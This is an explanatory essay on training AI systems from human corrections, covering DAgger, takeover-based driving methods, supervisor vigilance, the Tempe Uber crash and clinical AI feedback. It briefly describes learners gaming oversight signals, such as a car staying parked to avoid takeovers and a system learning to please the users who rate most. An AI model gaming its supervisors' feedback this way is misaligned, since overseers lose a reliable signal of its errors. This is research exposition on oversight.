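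These tests all involved outcomes that arrive within minutes or days, such as the depth of anaesthesia, a glucose reading or a step count. No learned policy for dosing sepsis patients appears to have been tested in a randomised trial. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how AI advice influences critical care physicians, but it estimates the value of the recommended treatments from past records.

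## What a learner gains from human corrections

A randomised trial can show what a different treatment would have done, but it may take years and thousands of patients. A person who understands the task can often tell immediately that an action is wrong and what would be better. The person may be mistaken, but the learner can get this information before anyone crashes or dies.

### Four kinds of feedback

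People can teach a system by demonstrating, rating, taking over or explaining, and the learner gets different information from each.

A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did in a situation. The learner can copy the action, but the record doesn't show whether the alternatives would have been equally good or disastrous. Demonstrations also cover only the situations that competent people get into.

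A *rating* is a judgment of something the system did, such as a score for one trip or a choice between two. People can rate driving that they couldn't do themselves. But a rating of a whole trip leaves the learner with the same credit assignment problem as an outcome. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) add in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* that ratings are noisy and that real-time control tasks need a lot of them.

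In a *takeover*, a supervisor takes control while the system is acting. The takeover shows when the supervisor objected and what they did instead, in a situation that the system's own actions led to and that a demonstration might never include. If the supervisor is paying attention, the moments without a takeover also suggest that the driving was acceptable.

An *explanation* gives the reason for a judgment, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a parked van. One explanation could apply to thousands of situations, but the learner has to connect it to what its sensors detect. In the slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggests that supervisors could save time by giving causes as well as yes-or-no labels. An easier substitute is to record where people look while they work. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a method that uses this gaze data to steer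 a learner towards the parts of an image that matter.

A learner can get much more from a correction than from an outcome, as the bad merge from the driving section shows. One van driver in a thousand would have failed to prevent a crash, so the merge succeeds 99.9% of the time, while waiting succeeds 100% of the time. To find out from results alone whether waiting is better, a developer would need about 8,000 merges of each kind, by the earlier formula for small effects, and about eight of the bad ones would end in a crash. A supervisor who checks the mirror and holds the car back can point out the mistake the first time, before anyone is hurt, and the correction shows the learner when the mistake happened and what to do instead.

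Human corrections are hard to check against outcomes, because a takeover prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was needed. If a supervisor takes over needlessly, the car arrives safely, just as it would after a necessary takeover, so results will rarely show that the supervisor is too cautious. This resembles the selective labels problem in medicine, where doctors' decisions determine which diagnoses anyone checks.

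The timing of a takeover can also be misleading, because people take over when they notice the danger, which may be well after the mistake. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A system that copies this will learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning not to get so close.

### Why small copying errors grow

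Plain imitation learning from records is called *behavioural cloning*. If the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in situations like the recorded ones, it can make more than Tε mistakes on a trip of T steps, because each mistake changes what happens next. A car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb has a view of the road that careful drivers seldom had, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and it may drift further.

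Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. If J is the expected total cost of a trip, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, a cloned policy π and the expert's policy π* satisfy

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.0001 and a trip of 1,000 steps, the extra cost could reach 100, although the error rate times the number of steps is only 0.1.

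A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. At that error rate, the policy has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake during the trip. If it never recovers, every step after its first mistake is also bad, which on average is half the trip. The expected number of bad steps is then about 48, roughly half the limit. A policy that recovered immediately would average one isolated mistake every ten trips.

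The formula gives a worst case that only some tasks reach. Developers have made plain copying work on several practical problems with careful engineering. Copying works best when mistakes tend to correct themselves, as when a car's steering straightens on its own.

### How DAgger collects better examples

Recording more good driving doesn't solve this problem, because good drivers still don't show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects examples from the situations the learner gets into. It works as follows:

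1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner's current policy performs the task, and the developer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
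5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In some versions, the expert also controls a share of the steps in early rounds, so that the learner doesn't spend all its time in situations a better policy would never reach.

With enough rounds, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learners themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The constant does not grow with T, and more rounds of training reduce it. If u is 1, the main term is 0.1 for the same trip, compared with 100 for plain copying.

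The improvement depends heavily on u. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the main term is 100 again. Corrections can teach a car to return to the middle of its lane but not to recover from a fatal crash, so in safety-critical tasks somebody also has to stop the learner from making irreversible mistakes.

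Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round of training gave the learner about 1,000 examples, or one lap of driving. Training on more laps of the person's own driving did not improve the learner, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. Fifteen laps is about 50 minutes of driving at five steering decisions a second.

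In a second test, on a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free. Learners that got stuck during training and received the right action learned to escape. Getting stuck is harmless in a game, but step 2 of DAgger would put a half-trained policy in control of a real car.

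People also find it hard to label the right steering angle for a car they aren't controlling. HG-DAgger, a later version of DAgger, therefore lets the supervisor take over whenever they see fit, and trains on what they do. In other versions the robot requests help. ThriftyDAgger, for example, does so when a situation seems unfamiliar or risky. Hoque (2024), in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, favours this approach because one person can then supervise several robots. But it works only if the robot can detect when it needs help, and a robot that misreads a situation with high confidence may not request it.

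### Learning the wrong cue

A policy can also match the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict most of the driver's braking from the light. On the road, that policy fails to brake when it should, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A policy trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

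This is called *causal confusion*. It is related to confounding, but here the learner mistakes a result of the expert's action for its cause.

The most common misleading cue is probably the expert's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute, for a few seconds. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action will match 99.7% of the recorded actions, missing only the two in every 600 where the braking starts and stops. But a car that starts with the brake off and always repeats its own last action will never brake.

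There is some evidence that this happens in realistic driving. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared policies with and without information about the car's recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
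| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in collisions is weak evidence by itself. However, the policy also did worse on the other two driving measures, and de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in several simpler tests. When they added the previous action to the learner's input, the policies needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

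A developer can't detect this problem by checking a policy against more recordings of good driving, because the false cue works there too. Corrections help because they give the learner cases where the cue doesn't match the right action. When the learner approaches a pedestrian without braking, the brake light is off, but the supervisor brakes. With enough cases like this, the learner learns to ignore the light.

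A learner may not need many corrections if it chooses well which cases to ask about. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to represent a policy for each possible combination of cues, then asked the expert about the situations where those policies disagreed most. On two simple control tasks, the method outperformed DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar scores on one task and tens of thousands on the other. The demonstrations came from a program rather than a person, and the method assumes that the developer can separate an image into distinct features, which is much harder on a real street.

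Asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games in the same study, so the researchers had to run the candidate policies and compare their total scores, which is learning from outcomes. They suspect that agreement with the expert was too poor a guide to good play. Ratings don't reliably solve the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a learner picked up the wrong cues from people's choices between pairs of attempts, even when it had many choices to learn from.

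### Blocking dangerous actions during training

Besides supplying examples, a supervisor can block a learner's dangerous actions before they take effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which a human supervisor checks each action the learner proposes. If the supervisor judges an action catastrophic, they replace it with a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The learner finds out that the action was bad without suffering the consequences. Meanwhile, a second program, the Blocker, learns to imitate the supervisor's decisions and later takes over the job.

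Two of the researchers supervised learners on three Atari games, for 4.5 hours per game. They chose outcomes to count as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The supervised learners caused none in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, supervision reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but the learner still found situations that the Blocker misclassified.

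In another test, the researchers penalised catastrophes heavily but stopped blocking them, and the learners never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. Once the learner had avoided catastrophes for long enough, further training weakened what it had learned about them, until it caused another. A supervisor who stops blocking because the system seems to have learned may therefore stop too early.

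The human work took little time only because the untrained learner made so many mistakes. Evans breaks the time for Pong into three numbers: 120 catastrophic actions to label, 166 actions to watch for each catastrophic one, and 0.8 seconds per action. Multiplied together, they give about 4.4 hours. If the learner had attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 actions, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Rare errors are hard to learn from even when a person judges them, because the person has to watch all the actions in between.

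The method also requires that someone can prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that were "locally avoidable". Losing an ordinary point in Pong wouldn't have qualified, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. In driving, someone can still stop a car that is about to cross a red light, but may notice too late to save a lorry that is going too fast on an icy bend.

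### Treating a takeover as a penalty

RLIF, the method proposed by Luo and colleagues, deals with late takeovers by ignoring the quality of the supervisor's action and learning from its timing. The reward is

r = −1 for the step just before a takeover, and r = 0 for every other step

Temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, spreads the penalty for a takeover back to the actions that preceded it, so the learner comes to avoid the situations that lead to takeovers. For example, if the penalty is −1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and an action reliably leads to a takeover 50 steps later, the action's value is about −0.99⁵⁰, or −0.61. At ten decisions a second, 50 steps is five seconds, so a mistake made five seconds before the driver braked would still get a clearly negative value.

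For this to work, the supervisor has to be more likely to take over when the system is acting badly, but doesn't have to act well. Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with versions of DAgger on simulated walking, hopping and hand-movement tasks. RLIF scored two to three times as high on average as the best DAgger version, and its advantage grew when the supervisor's actions were worse.

The supervisors in these simulations were programs. In the main model, the program used one policy to act and another, possibly much better, to decide when to take over. It intervened about 95% of the time when the learner's action fell far enough short of the second policy's standard. This tests whether RLIF can benefit from a supervisor who judges better than they act, but it doesn't show that human supervisors do. The researchers also had a person supervise a real robot arm on camera-based manipulation tasks,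 such as inserting a part, and they report that RLIF beat the DAgger-like methods there too.

A learner trained only to avoid takeovers may find unhelpful ways of doing so. If the supervisor never objects to a parked car, for example, staying parked gets the best possible score. Hand-written driving rewards with large crash penalties had the same fault, and in both cases somebody has to notice and correct it.

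### Learning to drive from takeovers

Several recent methods use both parts of a takeover, the supervisor's action and the action it replaced. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, label the supervisor's action with a high value and the replaced action with a low one. The learner then spreads these values to the steps when nobody intervened, again by temporal-difference learning. If the labels are +1 and −1, the training targets are

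Q(s, supervisor's action) = +1

Q(s, replaced action) = −1

Q(s, a) = γQ(s′, a′) for other steps

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The method needs no reward function or outcome signal. People supervised the experiments, which included driving in Grand Theft Auto V.

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this method so that the learner estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. They first compared the extended method, H-DSAC, with other methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where people could take over with a steering wheel and pedals. In this table, the safety cost increases by one for each collision during training, and the success rate is the share of test trips that reached the destination.

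| Method | Steps in training | Steps under human control | Safety cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 77% |
| Behavioural cloning | 50,000 | 50,000 | – | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 30% |
| Proxy value propagation | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |

The reward-based learner succeeded about as often as the best two methods, but needed 20 times as much driving and had over 200 times as many collisions. This is strong evidence that corrections work better than trial and error, at least for basic driving skills. The gap between the last two methods is small enough to be chance. Behavioural cloning failed completely, even though it learned from three times as much human driving as H-DSAC did, so the benefit of human input depended mainly on where and how people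 gave it.

The supervisors didn't prevent every collision. A safety cost of 32 in 50,000 steps is about one collision for every 1,600 decisions, which would be intolerable on a public road. (People driving the whole time had a cost of 23 over the same number of steps.)

Li and colleagues then trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, with a person ready to take over. It drove for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or 2.8 hours, though the paper rounds this down to about two. At first the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the person took over often. Takeovers became less frequent as it learned to drive straight, then more frequent again at around 50,000 steps, when it met more pedestrians, cyclists and cars. By 80,000 steps it could complete the route by itself. It also drove a route it hadn't trained on, which included a busy junction.

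This is impressive for a system that began with no driving policy, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that learning from corrections must be slow. But the vehicle did not have to learn to detect obstacles, because existing software did that and converted them into distances. A navigation system also gave it a list of checkpoints. The researchers give no total for the takeovers and ran no comparison method on real roads. At an average of 30 mph, the training run would have covered only 83 miles, a tiny fraction of the distance human drivers go between reported crashes. The experiment therefore shows that a few hours of corrections can teach ordinary driving, but not how the vehicle would handle rare emergencies.

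Cai and colleagues tried to get more out of each takeover. Their system predicts where the car will go over the next second if it continues its current action, and displays the path to the supervisor, who takes over if it leads to trouble. The learner then assumes that the supervisor's action a⁺ would have been better than its own action a⁻ at the next few predicted positions as well as the current one. It reduces the quantity

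−log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s)) − log π(a⁺|s)

The first term applies at the predicted positions and trains the learner to prefer the supervisor's action to its own. The second applies at the situations where the supervisor acted and trains the learner to copy the supervisor. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the supervisor's action and the learner's into a probability, and β sets how strongly that probability responds to the difference.

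In a 12-minute experiment in MetaDrive, a real person supervised the policy for 10,000 steps and controlled 2,900 of them. The policy then completed 76% of test trips, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation, which used 4,900 human-controlled steps, and 95% for the human expert.

The supervisor could also see the predicted path, which might explain some of the advantage. A test with a simulated supervisor suggests that the learning rule matters a lot on its own. With the same kind of takeovers, dropping the first term from the formula cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. The simulated supervisor was a neural network that first had to be trained for 20 million steps.

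There is a limit to how far one correction can stretch. Turning left may be right now and wrong half a second later. In the simulated tests, the method worked best when it applied each correction to four predicted steps, or 0.4 seconds, and did worse with many more. Hoque takes a different approach, generating 1,000 or more artificial interventions from ten human ones. By getting more from each correction, methods like these weaken the fourth premise of the argument for slow learning, about scarce supervisors. (*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further and hands most of the intervening to another AI agent.)

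### Can a learner surpass its supervisors?

It is reasonable to worry that learners that only copy people can't outperform them. Acemoglu's argument about hard tasks implies that the same limit applies to all learners that never see outcomes, but that claim is too strong.

A system that only copies people can still outperform the average person. Its developer can choose to copy only sober, attentive drivers, and the system won't get tired. Copying many people can also cancel out their individual errors. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Combining their judgments doesn't correct mistakes they all share, and doctors with similar training often do share mistakes.

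Methods such as RLIF are not limited by the supervisor's skill, because they don't copy the supervisor's actions. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous approaches to junctions, each of which would end in a crash without a rescue. The supervisor notices 95 of them and brakes late, which prevents the crash in four cases out of five. A system that copied the supervisor perfectly would still have 19 crashes from late braking and five from the approaches the supervisor missed. A system that learned to avoid everything the supervisor objected to would have only those last five crashes, so it would drive better than the supervisor even if it had never seen good driving.

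Human correction works because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. Passengers can tell that a driver is following too closely even if they drive badly themselves. The supervisors in the Atari experiments needed no skill at the games, because they only had to see that a catastrophe was about to happen and prevent it.

The system is still limited by people, but now by how well they judge rather than how well they act. In the example, the five unnoticed approaches remain no matter how long the system trains, because nobody penalises them. If the supervisor also objects to safe manoeuvres, the system will learn to avoid those too. Outcomes could eventually reveal both kinds of mistake, but only slowly, which is why corrections are needed.

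The experimental evidence that learners can surpass people is also weaker than the theoretical case. Luo and colleagues got their clearest results with simulated supervisors that they had deliberately made bad at the task. In both MetaDrive studies, the learned policies succeeded less often than the people did (83% against 97%, and 76% against 95%). These policies had very little training, so the results don't show that learners can't surpass people.

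The ceiling probably matters more in medicine than in driving. A supervisor in a car can see a gap closing and has a good idea of what will happen next. A doctor reading a sepsis patient's chart can recognise a gross overdose but may have no idea whether slightly more fluid over the next four hours would help. Doctors' doses vary so much that many would probably correct the same recommendation in different directions. A doctor can also miss an error entirely, as Hogarth's typhoid physician would have.

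Doctors can see things nobody wrote down, which gives them an advantage over a system trained on records. Ghoummaid and Shalit use this advantage in *When to Act and When to Ask*, where their system either recommends a treatment or defers to the doctor. For each patient and treatment, the system estimates the best and worst outcomes consistent with the records, given an assumed limit on hidden confounding. The penalty for recommending a treatment is the best outcome estimated for the alternative minus the worst outcome estimated for that treatment. In the cautious version, the penalty for deferring is the worst outcome estimated for the treatment the doctor didn't choose minus the outcome the patient actually had.

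Suppose the chance of recovery is between 60% and 80% with a drug and between 50% and 70% without it. Recommending the drug then has a loss of 70 − 60 = 10 points, and recommending against it has a loss of 80 − 50 = 30. If doctors gave the drug to patients like this one and 75% recovered, deferring has a loss of 50 − 75 = −25 points, so the system leaves the decision to the doctor. Where doctors' choices turned out badly and the ranges clearly favour one treatment, the system makes the recommendation itself.

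Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that, under certain assumptions, the doctor and model together do better than either alone. So a system can improve on the people who taught it without being better than them at every decision. They tested this on synthetic and partly synthetic data, where researchers can check what the other treatment would have done, not on hospital patients. The method also assumes that doctors will handle the deferred cases as well as they handled similar ones in the records, when no system was making the other decisions.

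## What it takes for a supervisor to be engaged

Learning from corrections depends on a supervisor noticing the mistakes. This is easy to arrange in an experiment, where sessions are short and an untrained learner makes frequent errors. It is much harder when a company tests a nearly finished self-driving car or a hospital uses an AI system every day, because the supervisors work long shifts and the system is usually right.

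### Four conditions

An engaged supervisor meets four conditions:

1. They are watching when the error happens.
2. They understand the task well enough to recognise the error.
3. They have time to act before the error causes harm.
4. They have the authority to act, and don't expect punishment for a false alarm.

The supervisor corrects an error only if all four conditions hold at once. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the supervisor will correct only 66% of the errors (0.9⁴).

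A safety driver in a test car understands traffic and can take the wheel at any moment, but they may have only a few seconds to react, and nothing forces them to keep watching. They also can't see what the software has detected, so they may not know whether the car is about to brake for a pedestrian or has failed to detect one. If they wait to find out, they lose time they need to react.

A doctor who signs off notes that an AI system wrote during an appointment has hours to act, full authority and first-hand knowledge of the patient. The hard part is watching for errors, because the doctor has to compare a fluent text with their own memory, perhaps at the end of a long day. They may spot a wrong drug name, but a symptom that the note leaves out is harder to notice because nothing on the page reminds them of it. The doctor's signature therefore doesn't prove that they checked the note.

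A remote operator sees the road through a video link and may be responsible for several cars. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, so even a one-second delay can make it too late to prevent a crash. Waymo's remote staff mostly respond to requests for guidance while the car's software does the driving. They can be engaged supervisors when a stationary car requests help with whether to pass a parked lorry, but not when a moving car fails to detect a cyclist.

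### Why attention fades as systems improve

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mostly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare failures. The operator also gets out of practice, but has to take over in the unusual situations that require the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training its operators.

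Her point about watching came from research on *vigilance*, the ability to stay alert for rare signals. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand move in small steps for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

Rarity causes misses even without a long wait. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. (Later experiments found that people could catch some of these misses if they had a chance to change their answer.)

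*Automation complacency* is a related problem, in which people check a system too little because it has worked well so far. Unlike a lapse of vigilance, it can begin before the person gets tired. It also follows from a reasonable judgment, since someone with other things to do should spend less time checking a reliable system. But the person may keep reducing their checks until they would miss a serious failure.

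Suppose a car needs one correction every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph. Its supervisor will wait about 333 hours between corrections. At four hours per shift, that is 83 shifts, or about four months of work. If the supervisor has to be looking during a particular five seconds, those seconds make up 1/240,000 of the wait. Such a car would still be far worse than a human driver, who goes about 50 times as far between reported crashes.

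### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official investigation report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensor records and video of the operator.

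| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
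| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never recognized that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no warning when the pause began. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

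Investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. The operator knew the system, had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and could take control at any time. She probably had enough understanding, time and authority to intervene, and the crash happened because she wasn't watching. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds.

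The problem at Uber went beyond one operator. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. Uber rarely checked its camera recordings, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

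Complacency is a more plausible explanation than a lapse of vigilance, because the show was playing before the car reached a public road. But we can't tell from a single crash how much of her behaviour came from trusting the car and how much from carelessness she would have shown in any job. The phone violations do suggest that the problem went beyond one operator.

### What silence and takeovers teach

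An inattentive supervisor also produces bad training data, because a supervisor who doesn't take over may have approved of the driving or may not have seen it. Suppose a car makes the same mistake 100 times, at moments unrelated to where the supervisor is looking, and the supervisor looks away 34% of the time, as the Tempe operator did. At best, the supervisor will correct 66 of the mistakes and miss 34. If the developer counts the absence of a correction as approval, those 34 examples will teach the system that the mistake was fine. If the supervisor misses more than half of the mistakes, most of the examples will teach the system the wrong behavior.

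A camera pointed at the supervisor can help, because the developer can discard periods when the supervisor made no correction but was looking elsewhere. A camera won't detect that a supervisor is facing the road but thinking about something else.

Takeovers are also harder to interpret than they seem:

takeovers per mile = (errors per mile × share of errors noticed) + needless takeovers per mile

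If takeovers fall by half, the car may be making half as many errors, or a complacent supervisor may be noticing half as many. Developers naturally treat a falling takeover rate as a sign of progress, so they need a separate measure of how many errors the supervisor misses to rule out complacency.

The number of needless takeovers depends on the supervisor's temperament. One careful driver may take over whenever a collision is three seconds away, while another waits until it is 1.5 seconds away. A system trained by the first will wait longer at junctions than one trained by the second, which will enter smaller gaps. If both train the same system and the first works nights, it may learn to drive differently after dark for no good reason.

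Company rules also affect the data. Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. This rule would have reduced unnecessary takeovers, but it also meant that the remaining ones came late. After a takeover, Uber asked operators to press one of two icons, one for potentially hazardous situations and the other for odd behaviour that wasn't dangerous. This is a simple way to separate serious errors from mild ones, although it records only the errors that the operator noticed.

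Some takeovers are mistakes. In one earlier incident, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. A system that treated every human action as correct would learn this mistake too.

Tempe is also an extreme case of a late takeover. The takeover came 0.02 seconds before impact, about five seconds after the software started losing track of the pedestrian. A method such as RLIF, which penalises the actions that led to a takeover, would still have to identify which of them was at fault. Uber's engineers could read the software's records, so they didn't have to infer the fault from takeovers. They changed the program so that it kept a pedestrian's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

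### Feedback from 1.6% of interactions

In hospitals, the lack of feedback from users is a problem on a much larger scale. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that answers clinicians' questions about patients from within an academic medical centre's electronic records. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each answer, but did so in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%) between September 2025 and April 2026.

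The small share would not matter much if it were a random sample. Over the 19 weeks used for testing, users rejected 168 of 427 rated answers, or 39%. A random sample of that size would give the true rejection rate to within about five percentage points. But people choose when to click, and the clicks alone can't show how much that skews the result. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the true rejection rate is about 11%. If satisfied users are five times as likely to respond, it is about 76%.

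The sample shows clear signs of not being random. Residents, who are doctors in training, used the system frequently but rarely gave feedback, while registered nurses gave it much more often. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, whereas nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. The physicians' complaints included false information and missing details, so they may have checked more closely or asked harder questions.

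Unell and colleagues could still predict rejections to some extent with a simple statistical model trained on past feedback. Before the system answered, the model estimated whether the user would reject the answer. They retrained it each week and tested it on the next week's feedback. Its AUC was 0.719, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a strict threshold, it flagged 25 answers and was right about 22 of them, but missed the other 146 rejections. With a loose threshold, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 accepted answers.

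This is useful for deciding when to add a warning or an extra check, but much of the predictive power came from knowing who was asking. A model that used only the text of the question had an AUC of 0.618. A model that ignored the question and used only the person's profession, their department and the language model that answered did almost as well as the full version. The feedback is therefore better evidence of which users tend to be dissatisfied than of which answers are wrong. A system trained to avoid rejections might learn to please the nurses who click most often and learn nothing from the residents who give no feedback.

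### How advice changes the person who gives the corrections

A supervisor who sees the system's recommendation before forming an opinion is no longer an independent judge of it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* provides the best recent evidence on this, from an experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. They read descriptions of complicated sepsis cases and chose fluids and vasopressors for the next four hours. Each physician handled four to six cases, all but one with AI advice. The advice took one of three forms, chosen at random. It gave a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

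Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance without seeing the AI's output. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

| | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

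Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also seemed to do better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Physicians who saw options to avoid did significantly worse than those who saw one recommendation, although the researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to encourage independent thinking.

When the AI's recommendation was poor, the physicians improved on it largely by adjusting it. They often chose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors, and these similar treatments were optimal much more often than those further from the recommendation. Some physicians wrote that disagreeing with the AI made them reconsider the case.

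This is encouraging for patients but a problem for anyone training a system on the physicians' decisions. Physicians chose the recommended treatment 8.0% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 26.8% of the time when they saw it, so about 70% of the agreement in the second case came from the advice. The increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good than when it was poor. A developer who counted agreement as approval would mostly be training the system on its own recommendations. The simplest fix is to record the physician's choice before showing the advice, at least in a sample of cases.

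The experiment probably shows physicians at their most alert. A typical session lasted 18 minutes, and the physicians knew researchers were studying their decisions. They saw at most five pieces of advice, most of which would have been wrong to follow exactly. A physician who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row might treat the next one very differently. The participants were also mostly academics willing to take part in a study of AI. Finally, agreement with five experts is only a proxy for what would have helped a patient.

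### Losing skill and gaining it

Supervisors may also become less skilled at a task if AI does part of it for them, which was another of Bainbridge's ironies. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

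All 19 doctors were experienced, so a fall of that size within three months would be alarming. But the comparison was observational, and other things changed along with the AI. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the earlier rate without it. This could mean that the doctors' own searching had got worse even when they had help, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall.

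People can also learn from AI. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with medical students in China who had never read scans. The students judged whether growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous. The researchers knew the right answers from surgery or three years of follow-up.

In the second experiment, 240 students did the last 15 scans without AI. Those who had never had AI help got 78% right. Those who had used AI on the first 15 scans got 88% right, and those who had seen only the AI's outlines and probabilities during a 25-minute training session got 82% right. The students therefore seem to have learned something from the AI that they could use without it.

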